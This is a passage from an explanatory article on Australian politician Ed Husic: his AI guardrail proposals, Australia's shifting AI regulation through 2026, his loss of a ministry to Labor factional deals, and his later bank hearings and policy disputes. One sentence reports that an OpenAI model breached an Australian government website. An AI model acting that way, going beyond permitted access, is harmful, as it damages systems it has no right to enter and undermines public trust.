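At the press conference, Husic argued for the guardrails on the grounds that Australians would use AI more if they trusted it. He cited research by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which less than half of the public thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. He also said generative AI could add up to A$115 billion to the economy by 2030. That was the top of a range starting at A$45 billion in a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group. Both had an interest in a high estimate.

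Husic thought most companies meant well but did not know what good practice involved. In a survey published the same day by the government's National AI Centre, around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI responsibly, but less than a third were following best practice. He wanted the voluntary standard to close this gap while the government worked on the law. The survey could equally support mandatory rules, since businesses that already believe they are using AI responsibly have little reason to adopt a voluntary standard.

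Husic was most emphatic about human control, saying that organisations must ensure "a person can take over from AI at any moment". The paper, however, accepted that constant human involvement could be impractical or even make a system less reliable. In those cases, it would be enough for someone to be able to review and reverse a decision afterwards. Husic also mentioned Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that had used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. It relied on crude income averaging rather than modern AI, so the example mainly supported letting people appeal against automated decisions of any kind.

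Husic told reporters that AI "should not be seen as universally bad" and praised Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software helps radiologists find cancer. When a journalist suggested labelling all AI-generated content, he was doubtful, because businesses would ask why they had to label low-risk material.

Husic did not say whether he hoped to have the guardrails in place by 2025, and when a reporter asked if they would cover overseas companies, he talked about the consultation instead. He said there had to be an "enforceable framework" but would not commit to fines. He also declined to choose between the three legal routes.

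The sharpest questions were about investment. A journalist said that two prominent Australian AI researchers, Toby Walsh and Anton van den Hengel, believed the country was massively underinvesting in AI, and that other governments were building up their industries while working on regulation, whereas Australia seemed to be working only on regulation. Husic replied that about 500 Australian companies were developing AI and could seek money from several programs, including the A$1 billion set aside for critical technologies in the National Reconstruction Fund. He said nothing prevented a company from building an Australian language model, but it would need a convincing business case and billions of dollars, mostly from private sources.

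This did not really answer the objection. The A$1 billion was not only for AI, and the fund had not yet invested any of it. Research tax support was more substantial, and in 2022–23 it went to AI and related projects worth A$478 million. But the direct AI programs listed in the proposals paper were small, including A$17 million for centres to help smaller businesses adopt AI and A$500,000 in prizes. Husic was right that regulation and investment were compatible, but he had much more to announce on regulation than on investment.

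### Why nothing became law

Submissions on the September proposals disagreed mainly about whether to pass a new AI Act or rely on existing laws. The Human Rights Commission favoured an Act, because existing protections were scattered and a person harmed by AI might struggle to prove it. Business groups, including the Business Council of Australia, generally supported regulating according to risk but wanted the government to use existing laws as far as possible. They worried that a broad definition of high-risk AI and a second set of rules would raise costs without making anyone safer. In November 2024 a Senate committee chaired by Labor senator Tony Sheldon recommended an AI Act for high-risk uses that would explicitly cover general-purpose models. Husic later supported an AI Act too.

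Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and Albanese called an election less than six months later, on 28 March 2025. To legislate in that time, the government would have had to choose an approach, agree on it in cabinet, draft a bill and pass it through a Senate that Labor did not control. Husic could not do this alone, because he had counted about a dozen areas of law that touched on AI, and many belonged to colleagues such as the Attorney-General and the communications minister. The government announced no decision before the election.

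The department drew much of its proposal from a Canadian bill, which lapsed in January 2025 when Canada's Parliament was suspended. That month, Donald Trump revoked the American order that the department had cited as a precedent for reporting large training runs. These events weakened the argument that Australia was only keeping up with similar countries, though they did not make the guardrails unworkable. Husic left the ministry in May without introducing a bill. His supporters regard his stance on AI policy as one reason for his removal, according to The Point's *Labor can't wait for an electoral collapse to find its courage* (2026).

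Parliament did pass one related measure from the Attorney-General's portfolio while Husic was minister. In late 2024 it amended the Privacy Act to make organisations disclose certain automated decisions, but delayed the requirement for two years.

### A change of direction

In June 2025 Husic publicly called for an AI Act, an option he had avoided choosing as minister. But two months later, in an interim report, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission thought those laws already covered many of the harms people feared, and that the government could amend them where they fell short. It saw AI-specific rules as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and feared that heavy regulation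 would put some of that gain at risk.

Husic disagreed. He argued that dealing with AI through one law after another would leave governments chasing each new problem, and that a single Act would give businesses more certainty. The commission reasonably pointed out that nobody had carried out a full, law-by-law review before proposing new duties. But Husic's department had already found that existing laws mostly applied to the businesses using AI and seldom to the companies developing it, a gap that such a review would be unlikely to close.

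His successor, Tim Ayres, put more weight on encouraging people to use AI and invest in it. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance built around six practices. Under the National AI Plan, released on 2 December, the government would rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, and would set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise on risks. The plan included neither the mandatory guardrails nor an AI Act.

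The government changed course again in 2026, this time under Albanese. On 15 July he launched an Office of AI in his own department. According to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026), the office would coordinate national standards on matters including energy, copyright, education and labour rights. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, Middleton (2026) wrote that some in the governing party wanted to offer AI companies legal exemptions, while others wanted to keep the technology tightly contained. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and the digital economy, told her that Australia would get the benefits of AI only if the government could guarantee safety and public confidence, much the same argument Husic had made in 2024.

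### The law in late 2026

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies would have to report security breaches and submit their most advanced models to independent checks, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The announcement followed a series of hacking incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model breached an Australian government website. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that companies would have six duties in all and that the regulator could impose significant penalties.

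These plans revive part of what Husic proposed, chiefly the testing and reporting duties for developers of powerful models. They are narrower than his guardrails, which would have covered any organisation using AI for a high-risk purpose, including the retailer with its hiring program. The November duties apply to companies developing the most advanced models, so they would not cover the retailer, and probably not the company that sold it the program. The national standards on labour rights might eventually do so.

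None of this is law yet. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's summary, gave early 2027 as the government's target for legislating the standards, but EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation on frontier companies. A joint parliamentary committee on AI is still holding hearings. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes one in October at which the deputy chair argued with Walsh, who had criticised the committee for going easy on an American AI executive.

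The delayed privacy duty takes effect first, on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely noted that, under the privacy regulator's guidance, the duty still applies when a person checks the result. A large retailer that ranks applicants by computer would probably have to disclose it. But Husic proposed much more than a line in a privacy policy, which few applicants will read and which gives them no new way to challenge a rejection.

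Husic's recent comments on AI have returned to employment, the subject he spoke about most in opposition. In November 2026 he said the government was facing "probably the toughest circumstances" of its time in office. Remeikis (2026) reported in *'Find courage' or lose voters to One Nation, Husic warns Labor* that he listed job losses caused by AI and the cost of living among the pressures on the government.

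## How he lost the ministry in 2025, and his work since

Labor won the election of 3 May 2025 in a landslide, and Husic increased his vote in Chifley. Five days later he lost his place in the ministry.

### Dividing 30 places

The size of the win changed the balance between the factions. In *Inside the Labor machine*, Smith, Curtis and Ransley counted 61 Left members, 59 Right members and two unaligned members in a caucus of 122, with a few seats still undecided. A strictly proportional split of the 30 ministerial places would give the Left 15 and the Right 14 or 15. In the previous term the Right had held 16 and the Left 14, according to Capital Brief's *Albanese's Left faction poised to secure more ministers*. The Left therefore had a good claim to one more place, which it received.

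The Right then had to decide who would fill its 15 places. The Left chooses its ministers from a single national pool, but the Right chooses state by state, so each state group has a reason to protect its own number of places. New South Wales had 11 ministers and Victoria five, although Smith and colleagues put each state's proportional share at eight. These totals include Left ministers, so they do not show exactly how far the New South Wales Right was over its share. The Victorian Right, led by the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, demanded more places.

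Two ministers from the previous term, Bill Shorten and Stephen Jones, had not stood again. With Husic and the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, also leaving, four places changed hands:

| Minister | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Shorten | Victorian Right | Retired |
| Stephen Jones | New South Wales Left | Retired |
| Mark Dreyfus | Victorian Right | Lost his place |
| Ed Husic | New South Wales Right | Lost his place |
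| Sam Rae | Victorian Right | Became aged care minister |
| Daniel Mulino | Victorian Right | Became assistant treasurer |
| Tim Ayres | New South Wales Left | Became industry and science minister |
| Jess Walsh | Victorian Left | Became early childhood education minister |

The Right had to give up one place to the Left, but Shorten's retirement had already freed one, so the Left's gains alone did not force out a sitting minister. Without further changes, the Right's Victorian group would have borne the whole loss. Marles kept that group's number the same by taking a place from New South Wales, so Husic lost his job. Dreyfus's removal did not change the numbers, because another Victorian from the Right replaced him. New South Wales still had ten ministers, two more than its proportional share, because the Left had replaced Jones with Ayres, who was from the same state.

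### Why Husic withdrew

Capital Brief reported that Marles was making calls the day after the election to have both men removed. In New South Wales, attention turned to four senior men from the Right: Husic, Chris Bowen, Tony Burke and Jason Clare. Smith (2025), in *Federal election 2025*, reported speculation that either Bowen or Husic would be pressed to step aside. Bowen and Burke were the most influential figures in the state's Right, and Burke was also close to Albanese. Husic had less protection and had already given way once, to Keneally in 2019.

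If the state groups cannot agree, members of the national Right can decide by ballot. Husic told the ABC's *Insiders* program on 11 May that he had volunteered to step down once it was clear Marles would not give ground. "I wasn't going to put my colleagues through that," he said of a ballot, as quoted in Curtis's *Husic takes aim at 'factional assassin' Deputy Prime Minister*. He thought Marles and his allies had deliberately left the dispute until the last minute, when a ballot was the only alternative.

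Husic might well have lost a ballot. Don Farrell, the trade minister and a leading figure in the South Australian Right, backed the changes, according to The Guardian's *Mark Dreyfus and Ed Husic dumped from Albanese's cabinet* (2025). Husic believed he could easily have won a ballot in 2019, but in 2025 he faced two of the faction's most powerful members.

Dreyfus personally appealed to Albanese to keep him, and members of the New South Wales Right tried to persuade the Prime Minister to save Husic. Albanese did not intervene. The caucus approved the list on 9 May in Husic's absence, and Albanese announced the portfolios three days later. He moved Anne Aly into cabinet, which would otherwise have had no Muslim member, and made Michelle Rowland attorney-general.

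### Rival explanations

A journalist asked Albanese whether he had fought for either man. "We have a process in the Labor Party Caucus," he replied, according to the transcript in Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*. He said his role was to allocate portfolios, under a system Husic had long supported. He described the rules accurately, but during the campaign, before the factions met, he had guaranteed five senior ministers their jobs, including Marles and Farrell. Husic said he would have liked to be on that list, and that no one "would have quibbled" if Albanese had used his authority after such a win.

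Husic put most of the blame on Marles. He said people expect a deputy prime minister to be "a statesman, not a factional assassin". Asked whether Marles had put his own ambition ahead of the party, Husic said "a lot of people would draw that conclusion".

The best evidence for this is the promotion of Rae, who had been in Parliament for only one term and was Marles's "numbers man", an organiser who counts and gathers votes. Dreyfus was a far more senior minister but not an important factional player. Michelle Grattan, a veteran political correspondent, wrote in The New Daily's *Two ministers and the Nationals discover the limits of loyalty in politics* (2025) that some people saw the move partly as preparation for a future leadership contest. The arithmetic did not require replacing Dreyfus with Rae, so the change looks like a reward for an ally. It is harder to know whether Marles was also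 thinking about the leadership, since most of what is known about his reasons comes from critics and journalists. As head of the Victorian Right, he had an ordinary reason to defend its share. Mulino, who has a doctorate in economics from Yale and had served in two parliaments, would have been a plausible minister under any system.

Husic also thought his comments on Gaza had hurt him. "I think it's been a factor in there," he told *Insiders*, adding that he would probably not have acted differently. He had spoken about the deaths of Palestinian civilians in cabinet and in public, and in 2024 he said many Muslim and Arab Australians felt the government was not listening to them. InDaily Queensland's *Dumped Husic labels Deputy PM a 'factional assassin'* (2025) mentions reported clashes in cabinet with Penny Wong, the foreign minister. But Wong belongs to the Left, which does not choose the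 Right's ministers, and there is no direct evidence that Marles or Farrell acted because of Gaza. Gaza may have mattered more to Albanese, who had less reason to rescue a minister who argued against the government's foreign policy.

The evidence that he lost his job over AI policy is weaker. His supporters made this argument in The Point 18 months later, after Ayres had abandoned the mandatory guardrails. Reports from May 2025 suggest a more indirect connection. The Guardian said Husic had frustrated some colleagues the year before by calling for a lower company tax rate to encourage AI and advanced manufacturing. They probably objected to him commenting on the Treasurer's portfolio, rather than to regulating AI.

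Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister also from the New South Wales Right, called the decision an "appalling denial of Husic's diligence and application" in technology policy. He said Albanese's failure to step in amounted to endorsing Marles's group. He also thought it showed contempt for the support Muslims had given Labor at the election, according to SBS's *Labor MP Ed Husic calls deputy PM 'factional assassin'*. Albanese, who comes from the Left, had reason to stay out of it because overruling the deal would have meant taking sides between two groups in the rival faction.

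Husic said he had "walked political deserts before", and he still supported the faction system. He told *Insiders* that it helped in "managing merit, moderating ambition and providing an orderly transition for renewal", and that the public had seen it at its best and now at its worst. He had some reason to be grateful to it, because his faction had given him Fitzgibbon's place in 2020.

### Questioning the banks

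Husic became chair of the House economics committee on 31 July 2025, having been its deputy chair from 2013 to 2016. According to the Parliament of Australia, he also joined the joint committee on public accounts and audit, which reviews the Auditor-General's reports. As economics chair, he can question the heads of large companies in public but cannot make them change anything.

The committee held two days of hearings with the four largest banks in November 2026. The banks had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). ANZ had cut 3,500 staff in a year while its profit rose 23 per cent to A$7.27 billion. Before the hearings, Husic accused the banks of sending Australian jobs overseas while making healthy profits. He had already called National Australia Bank's cuts to its technology,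 risk and compliance divisions "frankly disturbing". He also asked whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences.

The banks' evidence fitted his complaint about offshoring better than his worries about AI. National Australia Bank planned to cut 2,500 Australian jobs but attributed only 15 redundancies to AI, according to The Queenslander's *Big bank 'deeply sorry' for underpaying workers $127m* (2026). ANZ denied that AI was behind its cuts. One in five of National Australia Bank's 43,000 workers were in India and Vietnam. Its chief executive, Andrew Irvine, said this was partly because Australia did not train enough people with the right skills, although the bank hired only about 180 Australian graduates. Banks have an interest in playing down AI's role in job losses, and neither Irvine nor ANZ's Nuno Matos could promise that AI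 would not affect jobs in future.

Irvine also had to apologise for 15 years of underpayments, which affected 66,000 people. The day before he appeared, the workplace regulator had announced that the bank would pay A$172 million, including interest and pension contributions, to make up for A$127 million in unpaid wages. Irvine said two former executives had lost 30 per cent of their bonuses over the underpayments.

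The following week, Husic drew on the hearings to argue for higher wages on the *7am* podcast. He said he had asked the bank chiefs whether their own pay depended on productivity and could not get a straight answer, as Remeikis reported. He said the heads of the 100 largest listed companies earned about A$6 million on average, yet expected their workers' pay rises to depend on productivity. He wants low and middle earners to get pay rises above both inflation and productivity growth, to repair their living standards.

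The comparison is a good argument about fairness, but it does not settle the economic question. If pay rises faster than output per worker, the difference usually comes out of profits or is passed on in higher prices. Husic expects business to accept some of the cost, and he objects to companies that want government to cut its spending while also fixing problems they created. How much a company could absorb without raising prices would vary greatly, since a large bank has more room than a small café.

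### Disagreements with the government

His sharpest dispute with a minister since leaving the front bench has been over AUKUS, Australia's defence pact with Britain and the United States. Australia had planned to buy two used American nuclear-powered submarines and one new one before building its own in Adelaide. At the end of May 2026, a third used submarine replaced the new one in the plan. Husic said the deal had changed and called for a caucus vote on it.

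Marles, who is also defence minister, replied on 2 June that Husic was "very much entitled to his opinion" but that the government was "unambiguously supportive" of AUKUS. In the Department of Defence's *Defending Australia Summit 2026 Q&A* (2026), he said Labor's last national conference had overwhelmingly endorsed the pact. He argued that the change affected only one submarine, and would save money and spare the navy from running four classes at once. He also said that changing plans again would leave Australia relying for even longer on its ageing Collins-class submarines. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, called Husic's criticism "disingenuous".

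The conference vote came before the change, so it does not settle whether Labor should look at the deal again, as Husic argued. Marles's stronger argument is that any new plan, including the "plan B" Husic wanted the government to consider, would take years. In *Press Conference At Australian Parliament House*, opposition senator Paterson (2026) called Husic's demand a direct challenge to Marles's authority. Peter Garrett, a former Labor minister, was preparing a public inquiry into AUKUS at the time, so Husic was not alone in questioning the deal, even if some might suspect he held a grudge after May 2025.

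Husic has pressed the government to act sooner and go further on Gaza. In 2025 he called for sanctions on Israeli ministers and immediate recognition of a Palestinian state, and joined a large protest march across the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The government imposed sanctions on two Israeli ministers that June and, after initial caution about the timing, recognised Palestine in September. Husic still thinks its response is too weak. In the November 2026 interview he said failing to act would come to be seen as "a stain on the government".

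He also objected to how the government makes these decisions. Britain had asked Australia to join broad sanctions on Israeli settlers in the West Bank. Husic said he and his colleagues learned of the request only when Wong answered questions from non-government members at a Senate hearing. Cabinet often keeps diplomatic approaches confidential, but Husic said caucus members should not be "left in the dark" about such decisions.

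At home, he wants a gas tax, which he says would help prepare the economy for the end of coal and gas. He also wants a cap on the price of basic groceries, and cited figures from Foodbank, a food relief charity, that 3.6 million households were struggling to afford enough food, seven in ten of them for the first time. He believes former Labor voters are drifting to One Nation because they want to give politics "a kick in the shins" and think the major parties have no answers. Cheaper groceries might win some of them back, though probably not those who chose One Nation mainly for its position on immigration.

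Asked whether all this was a criticism of Albanese, Husic said the problem was "broader than that". He blamed a generation of politicians, shaped in the 1990s and 2000s, who still expect Rupert Murdoch's newspapers to punish them for taking a strong position. Husic agreed the papers would attack, but said their attacks did much less damage than 20 years earlier.
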